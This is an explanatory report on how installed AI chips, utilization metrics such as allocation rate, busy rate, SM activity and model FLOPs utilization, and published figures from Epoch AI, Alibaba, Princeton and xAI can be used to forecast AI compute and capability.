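# GPU utilization, token volumes and prices as signals for forecasting AI

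## Installed chips, their use, and AI capability

Companies train and run artificial intelligence on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in data centers. Some evidence of how heavily these chips are used is public. Cloud companies quote utilization rates, developers announce how many tokens (fragments of text) their models process, and there are market prices for renting a chip by the hour and for processing a million tokens. Analysts, investors and officials treat these figures as evidence of where AI is heading. The question is whether people outside the companies can use them to predict what will come next.

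The most useful measure depends on what one wants to forecast. Forecasting capability, meaning what AI models will be able to do, requires knowing how much computing a few leading developers put into research and training. The world total is a poor substitute, because much of it goes to answering users' questions or ranking social media posts. Forecasting whether AI investment will last requires knowing how many hours customers pay for and at what price, compared with what the chips cost. Paid hours differ from working hours, since a rented chip brings in revenue even while idle, and a chip running its owner's internal research brings in none. For overseeing AI through its computing power, a worldwide average is nearly useless. Inspectors need to know which organization runs how many chips at which site, and whether those chips are training a new model or serving an old one.

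### Two measures of capability

Forecasters need a number for capability before they can forecast it, and two are in common use. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that also produces most of the public estimates of chip numbers. The ECI combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so that the overlapping results reveal both how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. The fitted curve is logistic. In simplified form,

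expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and s its slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Scores close to 0% or 100% barely separate one model from another; scores in the middle do.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so the zero is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, since a developer can tune a model to do well on particular ones. Old scores also shift a little whenever new results enter the fit.

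The other measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, often 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that it works for two hours. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, but the conversion is rough and comes from a single date.

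### Chips, operations and tokens

The most common AI chip is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which descends from chips made for graphics. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips are GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work. People often call all of these chips "GPUs". They are good at doing a very large number of simple calculations at once. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its peak speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on numbers stored in 8 bits.

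Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. At peak speed, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to do that much computation, and 100,000 of them would need 29 days. Real runs take longer because no chip sustains its peak speed. Larger runs may well have happened since, but outsiders have had little data on closed models from early 2025 onward.

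Inference, or running a finished model, has two stages that load a chip very differently. In prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once, and working on thousands of tokens together keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on the last. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again but does little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units wait on memory. Operators reduce this problem by decoding for many users at once, but a chip can still be busy every second of the day while performing only a small fraction of the operations it could. A utilization figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the chip was doing.

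### How many chips there are

AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so a simple count would be misleading. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database built on financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, converts chip counts to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on specifications, and real performance can differ, especially in decode, where memory matters more than arithmetic. A newer measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and by that measure the world's capacity to run AI agents has grown considerably faster than its peak rate of operations.

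By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI finds hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

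The 2.5-fold figure describes growth in yearly additions, not in the whole stock, though the two growth rates converge if additions keep growing at that pace. Extrapolating that pace through 2026 gives a little over 50 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of the year. Recent shipments make this believable. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. Those shipments equal a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025.

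The largest known data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Its computing equipment could draw an estimated 946 megawatts in June 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Amazon's New Carlisle campus would surpass that in October, with 1,037 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, the record for power in a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so electricity use alone understates the growth in computing capacity.

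### Who owns the chips and who uses them

AI compute is concentrated in both ownership and location. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Hyperscalers are very large general cloud companies, except for Meta, which is an internet company on that scale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

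The companies that use AI chips are often not the ones that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from hyperscalers and from neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its capacity goes to its cloud business, and its laboratory Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses. At Meta, outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that about half the chips ran the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Developers may also rent their data centers to rivals, as SpaceXAI did in 2026 when it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

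Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers had available, rented or owned.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
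| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI concluded that these developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute. That conclusion depends on how many of the chips sold were already running, which the same analysis puts at roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share would be 51% at the low end of that range and 38% at the high end. Either way, a large part of the world's chips was used for something other than frontier AI. The leaders' share is rising, since OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year while the world's tripled in 2025.

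The estimate for OpenAI is the best founded because OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chips by assuming a mix of chip generations, and gets a broadly similar answer from OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and plausible rental prices per GPU-hour. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and training combined, whereas in 2024 a higher share had gone to research and training. A forecaster who used the growth of OpenAI's fleet to measure the growth of its research effort would therefore have overestimated how fast that effort grew.

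### From installed chips to useful compute

An installed chip is only the capacity to do work. A simple accounting identity connects the two:

**useful compute = chips installed × share running × share allocated × share of time busy × efficiency while busy**

Each share applies to what remains after the previous one. Some installed chips are not yet running because they still need power, cabling or testing. Some running chips have no job or customer assigned to them. An assigned chip is idle part of the time, for instance while its user fixes a bug or a program waits for data. A busy chip runs below its peak rate of operations, for the reasons seen in decode. The result is measured in H100-equivalents working at full speed.

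If, for illustration, 80% of 20 million H100-equivalents are running, 90% of those are allocated, the allocated chips are busy 70% of the time, and busy chips reach 35% of their peak, the total output would equal that of about 3.5 million H100s running constantly at peak. That is less than a fifth of the starting figure, even though none of the four shares looks alarming by itself.

Outsiders know the first factor best. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing chips and has disclosed shipments of its main product lines, and permits and satellite images reveal the large data centers. The resulting figures are still estimates. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, and the figures for Amazon's Trainium are the least certain. The data also count all delivered chips, including any that have not been installed or have gone out of service.

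The share of chips running is also an estimate, and a cruder one. CoreWeave said it needed about three months to install hardware in May 2025 and only weeks by late 2025, but chipmakers may book a sale well before the cloud company receives the chips. If the delay between sale and operation is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. A short delay lowers the total this much only because the stock grows so fast that a large part of it is always new.

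The last three factors are mostly secret. Developers rarely disclose even which chips they have, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes, let alone how heavily they use them. If an outsider knew only that allocation was between 80% and 100%, busy time between 50% and 90%, and efficiency between 20% and 50%, the product of the three could be anywhere from 8% to 45%, a wider range than the uncertainty about the number of chips.

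A share cannot exceed 100%, so none of these can keep rising for long, while the number of chips has been multiplying every year. Doubling the product of all the shares would add as much useful compute as about eight months of growth in the chip stock at its 2025 rate, and operators could hardly do it twice. Over several years, the chip count therefore dominates a forecast of compute, and not knowing utilization does limited harm. Over a few quarters, or for a single company or site, the shares can be decisive. They determine whether a cloud company covers its costs this year and help show whether a particular cluster is training a model. In these cases, outsiders also have to rely on whatever "utilization rate" an operator chooses to publish, which can refer to any one of the last three factors.

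## What the different utilization metrics measure

Operators use "utilization" for at least five quantities. The coarsest is the allocation rate, followed by billed utilization, the busy rate, SM activity and model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Any of the first four can be high while the next one is low.

### Allocated chips and paid hours

The allocation rate is the share of installed chips that the operator has assigned to a job or customer. *Kant* (2025), a paper on a scheduling system for large AI clusters, defines it in two ways. The first is the number of GPUs that jobs occupy at a given moment divided by the number available. The second is allocated GPU-hours divided by available GPU-hours, which gives an average over time. In the second version, a GPU counts as allocated from the moment the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines) reserves it, even if the job's software is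 still loading.

Operators read the allocation rate from their scheduler, but outsiders learn it only if the operator publishes it. The rate also depends on whose scheduler it comes from. A cloud company that has leased a whole data center to one developer has allocated 100% of it, though the developer may have jobs for only 70% of the chips.

A high allocation rate does not show that the jobs assigned to the GPUs have started. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40 million job records from a GPU cluster of the Chinese company Alibaba. In 52.7% of them, the job never became ready to run, although the scheduler had placed it on a machine with enough GPUs. This is a share of records, not hours, so it does not measure how much of the cluster's time was lost.

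Large jobs are even harder to place, because a training run that needs 1,000 chips cannot proceed with 990. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a study of Google's TPUs, therefore uses a stricter measure that counts only the time when a job has all its chips simultaneously. The result was above 95% for jobs of every size.

Billed utilization is the share of a chip's hours that somebody pays for. A cloud company knows it from its invoices, and investors can estimate it from revenue, rental prices and the number of chips. It falls far below the allocation rate when the owner uses the chips itself, as Google does with the TPUs it assigns to Google DeepMind.

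Billed utilization is a poor measure of whether the chips are working, because customers who reserve GPUs usually pay for them day and night. Zhang and Liao report that Cast AI, a company that sells software for reducing cloud bills, surveyed more than 23,000 clusters and found an average GPU utilization of only 5% in business settings. Cast AI has an interest in finding waste, and most of these clusters probably belong to ordinary businesses rather than AI developers. Still, the survey shows that customers can pay for far more GPU hours than they use.

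### Busy chips and active processing units

Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi displays the busy rate as "GPU utilization". Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time when at least one kernel, a small program for the GPU, was running. Each measurement covers between a sixth of a second and one second. Anyone who can log in to the machine can read the busy rate, whether they own or rent the chip.

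The busy rate shows whether a chip is doing something, but not how much of the chip is in use. A GPU divides its work among many processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Nvidia's A100 has 108 of them, and the H100 variant used in the tests described below has 132. A program that runs continuously on one SM of an A100 can produce a busy rate of 100% while the other 107 are idle.

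SM activity corrects for this. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for its data center monitoring software, defines it as the fraction of time an SM had at least one active warp, averaged over all SMs. A warp is a group of threads that an SM executes together. The program on one of 108 SMs would have an SM activity of about 1%. A program has an SM activity of 20% if it uses every SM for a fifth of the time or a fifth of the SMs all the time.

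Nvidia says that effective use requires SM activity of at least 80%, and that a value below 50% probably indicates a problem. But the chip may be calculating little even at 100%, because a warp waiting for data from memory counts as active.

Fewer people can see SM activity than the busy rate, because Nvidia's monitoring software needs administrator rights to read the SM counters. On Hopper and later GPUs, nvidia-smi can also display SM figures, according to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026). In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) observed SM utilization above the busy rate, which seems impossible by definition. They attribute this to the SM figure's dependence on clock cycles, whose number per second varies with the chip's clock speed.

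### The Princeton cluster study

The size of the gap in practice depends on the jobs. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) measured it on a research cluster at Princeton University with 89 servers and 319 A100 GPUs. In fall 2024, a program on every server read SM activity and other counters every 100 milliseconds, the shortest interval Nvidia's software allows. Most earlier studies of this kind sampled every one to 100 seconds and relied on the busy rate. The program ran for several months, but the analysis covers only the last ten days, for which the researchers knew exactly which job had used which GPU. In that time, 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs.

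Overall compute utilization was 29%, and memory utilization was 16%. Half of the jobs had an average SM activity below 5%. One in ten single-GPU jobs averaged more than 50%, as did one in three of those that ran for over eight hours. The low utilization came mostly from jobs that ran but used a small part of their GPU. Forgotten or unnecessary reservations explain little of it, because jobs that never used their GPU took up only 2.8% of the reserved time.

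Large jobs had gaps too. In one job, probably AI training, 16 GPUs stood idle for one second out of every seven over 12 hours. The network between the servers was the bottleneck. A monitor that took a reading every ten seconds would have missed the pattern.

Meanwhile, the median wait was nearly two hours for a job that needed a single GPU and two days for one that needed several. Clusters like this one give each job exclusive use of whole GPUs until it ends, however little of their capacity it uses. The scheduler also had to rely on run times that users must specify in advance, and only about a fifth of these were within a factor of two of the actual duration.

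A cluster can therefore have both long queues and low utilization, because jobs queue when the scheduler has no more chips to assign, even if the assigned chips are not working at capacity. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination on another university cluster, with 219 GPUs. Its compute utilization averaged 19.8% over a week, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than they typically ran. Wang and colleagues blame fixed quotas for each group of users rather than weak demand. In their simulation, a scheduler that lends out unused quota and lets some jobs share a GPU cut the average wait by 46% without additional chips.

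Reports of a "compute shortage" are therefore evidence about allocation and prices, but not about how much computation takes place. A low utilization figure is also weak evidence that demand is falling. The percentages themselves do not apply to frontier AI companies. At Princeton, two chemistry-related departments reserved 61% of the GPU time and computer scientists 5%, and only seven jobs ran on more than one server. A company that trains one model on thousands of chips has far more reason to keep them busy.

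### Model FLOPs utilization

MFU compares the arithmetic that a model requires with the arithmetic its chips could have done. For a training run, the usual approximation is

**MFU = 6ND / (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)**

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. "Chips" is the number of chips in the run, "peak FLOP/s" is the maximum number of floating-point operations one chip can do per second, and "seconds" is the length of the run.

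*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. Processing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 more operations per parameter. The full formula adds a term for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This term grows with the length of the text but is often small enough to ignore.

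The numerator of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) includes only the operations that the model needs. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. This extra work keeps the GPU's streaming multiprocessors active but does not raise MFU, so MFU is a better measure of progress than any counter on the chip.

The AI company Reflection published all the necessary numbers for its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The main training run took 21.9 days, or 1.89 million seconds, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, for which Reflection assumes a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. The calculation is then:

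- Operations needed: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP
- Operations possible: 6,144 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 1.89 million ≈ 2.62 × 10^25 FLOP
- MFU: 3.34 × 10^24 / 2.62 × 10^25 ≈ 13%

Reflection itself reports an MFU of 21%. Both numbers are right, but they cover different periods. The 21% describes the run while it was going smoothly. After each crash and restart, the job took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of full speed, and including these slow phases lowers the average to 18%. The formula also includes the time when the run made no lasting progress. Reflection counts 77% of the 21.9 days as productive and attributes the rest to failures, restarts, lost work and 1.7 days in which the cluster ran other work. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the formula's result.

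Because of this difference, an outsider who multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and an MFU of 21% would overestimate Beam's training compute by more than 60%.

The developer can always calculate the MFU, but outsiders can do so only if the developer discloses all the inputs. More often, outsiders assume an MFU to infer how much compute a cluster delivered or what a training run cost.

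### Number formats and sparse models

A chip has a different peak for each number format. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses the 16-bit figure. If a training run sustains 400 trillion operations per second on each H100, its MFU is 40% against the 16-bit peak and 20% against the 8-bit peak. The convention is to use the peak for the format the model trains in. Beam trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, so Reflection used the 16-bit peak.

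Combining MFU with chip counts can cause errors because Epoch AI's H100-equivalents use 8-bit peaks, whereas many published MFU figures use 16-bit peaks. A forecaster who multiplies a fleet's 8-bit capacity by a 16-bit MFU of 40% will estimate twice the real output.

Chip specifications may also list a "sparse" peak, which applies only if half of the numbers in a matrix are zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary 16-bit peak of 835 trillion operations per second for the H100 NVL, a variant of the H100, and a sparse peak of 1,671 trillion. Using the sparse peak by mistake halves the calculated MFU.

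For sparse models, N in the formula should be the number of parameters used per token, not the total. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to "experts", and each token passes through only 8 of the 256 experts in a layer. It uses 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters per token. Using the total would give an MFU of 274%, which is obviously impossible. The mistake might be harder to notice in a model that uses a larger share of its parameters. If a model uses a third of them for each token and has a true MFU of 20%, using the total gives a believable 60%. This can happen in practice, since the benchmark *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) uses the total when the number of active parameters is unknown.

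A sparse model can be worth training despite a low MFU, because it can learn more per chip-hour than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters. Chips lose time sending tokens to whichever chips hold their experts, which lowers MFU, but the sparse model needs far less arithmetic per token. Comparing two companies' MFU therefore does not show which of them gets more capability from its chips.

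### Compute-bound and memory-bound work

A chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can do arithmetic on them. Work is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and memory-bound if the fetching takes longer. The H100 NVL can do 835 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so work on it is compute-bound if it requires more than about 214 operations (835 / 3.9) for each byte fetched, and memory-bound if it requires fewer.

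Decode, in which a model generates its output token by token, falls far below that line. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition for each new token. For a single user, that is one operation per byte, so even with memory running at full speed, the arithmetic units could reach only 1/214 of their peak, or about 0.5%. With 32 users at once, each fetched parameter is used for 32 tokens, and the limit rises to about 15%. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. A 2,000-token prompt allows roughly 2,000 operations per byte, which makes the work compute-bound.

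Siavashi and colleagues measured prefill and decode on one H100 NVL with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. In the main matrix multiplications, arithmetic throughput averaged 92% of the peak in prefill and 7.9% in decode, with up to eight users at a time. During decode, most of the chip's SMs had work, and its memory ran at about 64% of the maximum rate. Because warps that wait for memory count as active, a chip running decode can show a busy rate near 100% and high SM activity while its MFU is very low.

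Even the 7.9% figure overstates the useful arithmetic. An H100 multiplies matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and when there are fewer tokens than that, it fills the remaining rows with zeros. The counter includes the operations on these zeros. For one part of Llama-3-8B with a single user, useful arithmetic was only about 0.11% of the peak. Engineers often call this counter "SM utilization", although it measures throughput, not SM activity.

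Serving many users together raises MFU a great deal. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports an MFU of about 0.1% for an audio model that handled one request at a time on an H100, and about 10% after a switch to software that batches requests. The gains are limited because the chip must store data about each user's earlier text and read it separately for each user. When Siavashi and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model texts of about 16,000 tokens, the chip had room for only four users' data. Larger batches can also make each user wait longer.

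These tests used a single chip and small or medium-sized models, so their results don't estimate utilization at a large AI service, which spreads its models over many chips and has more users to batch. But they show why a low MFU in inference doesn't necessarily mean that a chip has spare capacity. If the memory is already working as fast as it can, the chip can produce more tokens only if more users share each reading of the parameters.

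### Why reinforcement learning has a low MFU

Training used to be mostly compute-bound, because a model that learns from existing text can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems or programming assignments and receives a score, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to write each attempt token by token, so much of this training consists of decode and is memory-bound for the same reason as generating a chatbot's answers.

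*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that writing the attempts took 64% to 82% of each training round in its experiments, and that over 90% of that time was decode. Some attempts are much longer than others, so if the whole batch has to finish before the model can learn from it, most GPUs run out of work while the last few attempts continue. In one test, average throughput per GPU fell from 13.7 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion near the end of the round. *BatchGen* (2026), which describes a system for large-batch inference, reports that these last attempts take up 30% to 80% of the writing time.

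Developers can avoid much of the waiting by generating new attempts while the model is still training on earlier ones. Reflection did this for Beam, on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. For every GPU that updated the model's parameters, 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs ran inference, so roughly four-fifths of the chips in this training run were doing the same kind of work as chips that serve customers. Running both in parallel keeps the chips busy, but it does not make decode less memory-bound.

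Nobody outside the leading companies knows their MFU in reinforcement learning. To estimate the cost of training runs, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for training on existing text. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. At an MFU of 5%, the same number of operations takes four times as many chip-hours as at 20%. As developers move more of their training to reinforcement learning, their chips will perform fewer operations per hour, even if they are just as busy. A forecaster who applies the MFU of older training runs to a new cluster will overestimate its training compute.

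### Which metric answers which question

None of the five metrics shows how close a chip is to its limit during decode, so the table also includes memory throughput.

| Question | Metric | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator still have chips to assign? | Allocation rate | The operator |
| Do customers pay for the chips? | Billed utilization | The cloud company; investors can estimate it |
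| Is a machine standing idle? | Busy rate | Anyone who can log in to the machine |
| Could several jobs share one chip? | SM activity, together with memory use | Administrators; on newer chips, also users of nvidia-smi |
| How much useful arithmetic did a training run perform, relative to its chips' peak? | MFU | The developer; outsiders if it discloses the inputs |
| Can a chip that is writing tokens take on more work? | Memory throughput and free memory | Administrators |

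## Published utilization figures and outside estimates

Published utilization figures for AI chips range from 5% to 93%. Much of the spread comes from the choice of metric and the kind of work, though some operators also run their chips much better than others.

### Large training runs

Developers of large models usually report MFU. In 2022, Google reported 46% for PaLM, a language model trained on 6,144 TPUs. In 2024, ByteDance reported 55% for its training system MegaScale on 12,288 GPUs, and Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. These were dense models, which use every parameter for each token, and the figures exclude time lost to crashes. Reflection's 21% for Beam in 2026 is much lower, partly because Beam is a sparse model.

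According to Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025), GPU servers used for training are operational only 80% of the time, and even well-optimized models reach just 35% to 45% of the chips' peak while they run. Multiplying the two gives 28% to 36% of peak over all hours. This lower range is the better starting point for estimating how much training a cluster can do in a year, although developers tend to quote the higher one. Utilization can be even lower, as in Beam's main run, which averaged 13% from start to finish.

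### The xAI memo

The best-known figure of 2026 is an MFU of about 11% for xAI, which had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Information reported it as xAI's MFU over the preceding weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in a memo. In April, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* described an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had just become president of xAI. Nicolls called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. A researcher at a rival company said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%, but that 11% was shockingly low.

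Other outlets treated the 11% as the share of chips in use. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* equated it with about 60,000 working GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* concluded that 89% of the computing power was going to waste. But MFU doesn't count idle chips, and no developer gets close to 100%. Compared with a good result of 40%, the calculation is:

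500,000 × 11% / 40% ≈ 140,000

xAI's GPUs did about as much useful arithmetic as 140,000 well-run GPUs. That is over 70% less than a strong competitor would have achieved with the same number of GPUs as xAI. The loss could come from slow software, waiting for the network, idle time or all of these. If typical competitors reach only 30% utilization, the equivalent is about 180,000 GPUs.

This calculation assumes that the 11% applied to the whole fleet, but Nicolls was writing about training, and xAI also needed chips to serve its chatbot, Grok. The published accounts don't specify which peak xAI used or whether it counted the hours between jobs. If xAI trained with 16-bit numbers but divided by the 8-bit peak, dividing by the 16-bit peak, as is usual, would give 22%. If the figure included failures and gaps between jobs, it would be close to Beam's 13%. Nicolls's wording makes a harmless explanation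 less likely, but outsiders can't rule one out.

Explanations for the low figure differ. The Information points to bursts of training alternating with quieter periods while researchers study the results. Tom's Hardware, citing the South Korean bank Mirae Asset Securities, blames the mix of chips in the Colossus 1 data center, which has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. When such chips train one model together, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at every step.

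This waiting lowers utilization, but not by enough to explain the 11% figure. The H100 and H200 have the same peak rate of arithmetic, and a GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast. If all 220,000 chips worked on a single run at the pace of an H100, they would use 220,000 / (200,000 + 20,000 × 2.5), or 88%, of their combined peak, which would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%. Tom's Hardware also applies the 11% figure to Colossus 1 alone, which held less than half of the GPUs that The Information counted.

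The 11% figure describes a few weeks in spring 2026 and is a poor guide to the company's current fleet. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the planned additions would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million GPUs, which implies that about 780,000 were already in place. Rivals now rent some of these chips. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has warned SpaceX engineers they can be fired for wasting GPUs.

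### Alibaba's shared cluster

In *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed six months of 2025 records from an Alibaba cluster in which 81 departments share 155,410 AI chips. Online inference, which answers live requests, made up 55% of the workload. Offline inference, such as testing models or generating data in bulk, made up 22%, and training made up 20%. About 70% of the GPU-hours for online inference went to recommendation systems and other conventional models rather than chatbots. The records exclude the training of Alibaba's largest models, which typically runs on separate clusters.

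High-priority jobs, which have guaranteed access, occupied an average of 68% of the chips. Alibaba offers the remaining capacity at a discount to "spot" jobs, which it stops when a high-priority job needs the chips. Including spot jobs, the allocation rate was 93%. Departments can also put a service on standby during quiet hours in return for a rebate, and spot jobs used 90% of the GPU-hours this released. When the service needs its chips back, the spot job releases them in an average of 13 seconds.

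The scheduler filled 25% of the cluster with spot jobs, which were discounted and could wait. An outsider who saw only the two percentages could mistake the difference for a surge in demand. A published allocation rate is hard to interpret unless the operator also reveals the share taken by spot jobs. The difference was larger for some advanced chips. High-priority jobs occupied 55% of the Nvidia H800s, and spot jobs raised the rate to 87%.

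The cluster can also run out of room for large jobs well before the allocation rate reaches 100%. 28% of the idle GPUs were unusable for a job that needed eight GPUs and 128 processor cores on one machine, because their machines had too few free GPUs or cores. When Li and colleagues checked, the cluster's A100s had room for eight 128-GPU jobs if each job could spread across the network, but for none if all of a job's GPUs had to connect to the same switch, as users often request for speed.

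Despite the high allocation rate, median SM utilization in online inference was only 6%. Li and colleagues collected utilization data through driver software such as NVML, which also supplies the busy rate, so the figure may not match SM activity as Nvidia's monitoring software defines it. Either way, it doesn't mean that Alibaba could have served the same users with 6% of the chips. Generative models used only 5% of their chips' SMs but 94% of the memory, leaving little room for another model. Conventional models used 6% of the SMs and 20% of the memory, so they could share chips more easily, but operators avoid sharing them because one job can slow down another.

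The median also depends heavily on how one groups the jobs. It was 26% for tasks running Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, but less than 3% for those running BERT, an older language model. A single median for the whole cluster mostly reflects its mix of models and can hide a few large services that are much busier than the rest.

Online inference at Alibaba varied with users' daily activity, while training kept GPUs busy around the clock. The Information describes the opposite pattern, with irregular training and steadier inference. The two accounts probably refer to different kinds of training, since a long run continues overnight but a researcher's short experiments do not. In either case, operators can run less urgent work on idle GPUs, as Alibaba does, so a daily dip in user requests doesn't necessarily lower utilization across the whole fleet.

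### Business clusters

Cast AI's 5% figure comes from customers' clusters on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. The clusters all run Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing programs across machines. Cast AI measured GPU utilization directly, before the customers switched on its automation features, and the GPU data extend to April 2026.

This timing excludes the effects of Cast AI's product, but the organizations in the sample all went on to use software for reducing waste, so they may have had more waste than most. The report also uses "GPU utilization" for more than one quantity. In one example, utilization rises from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after several jobs start sharing each GPU. That measure appears to be the number of GPUs that jobs request for each physical GPU, and it can't be the one behind the 5%.

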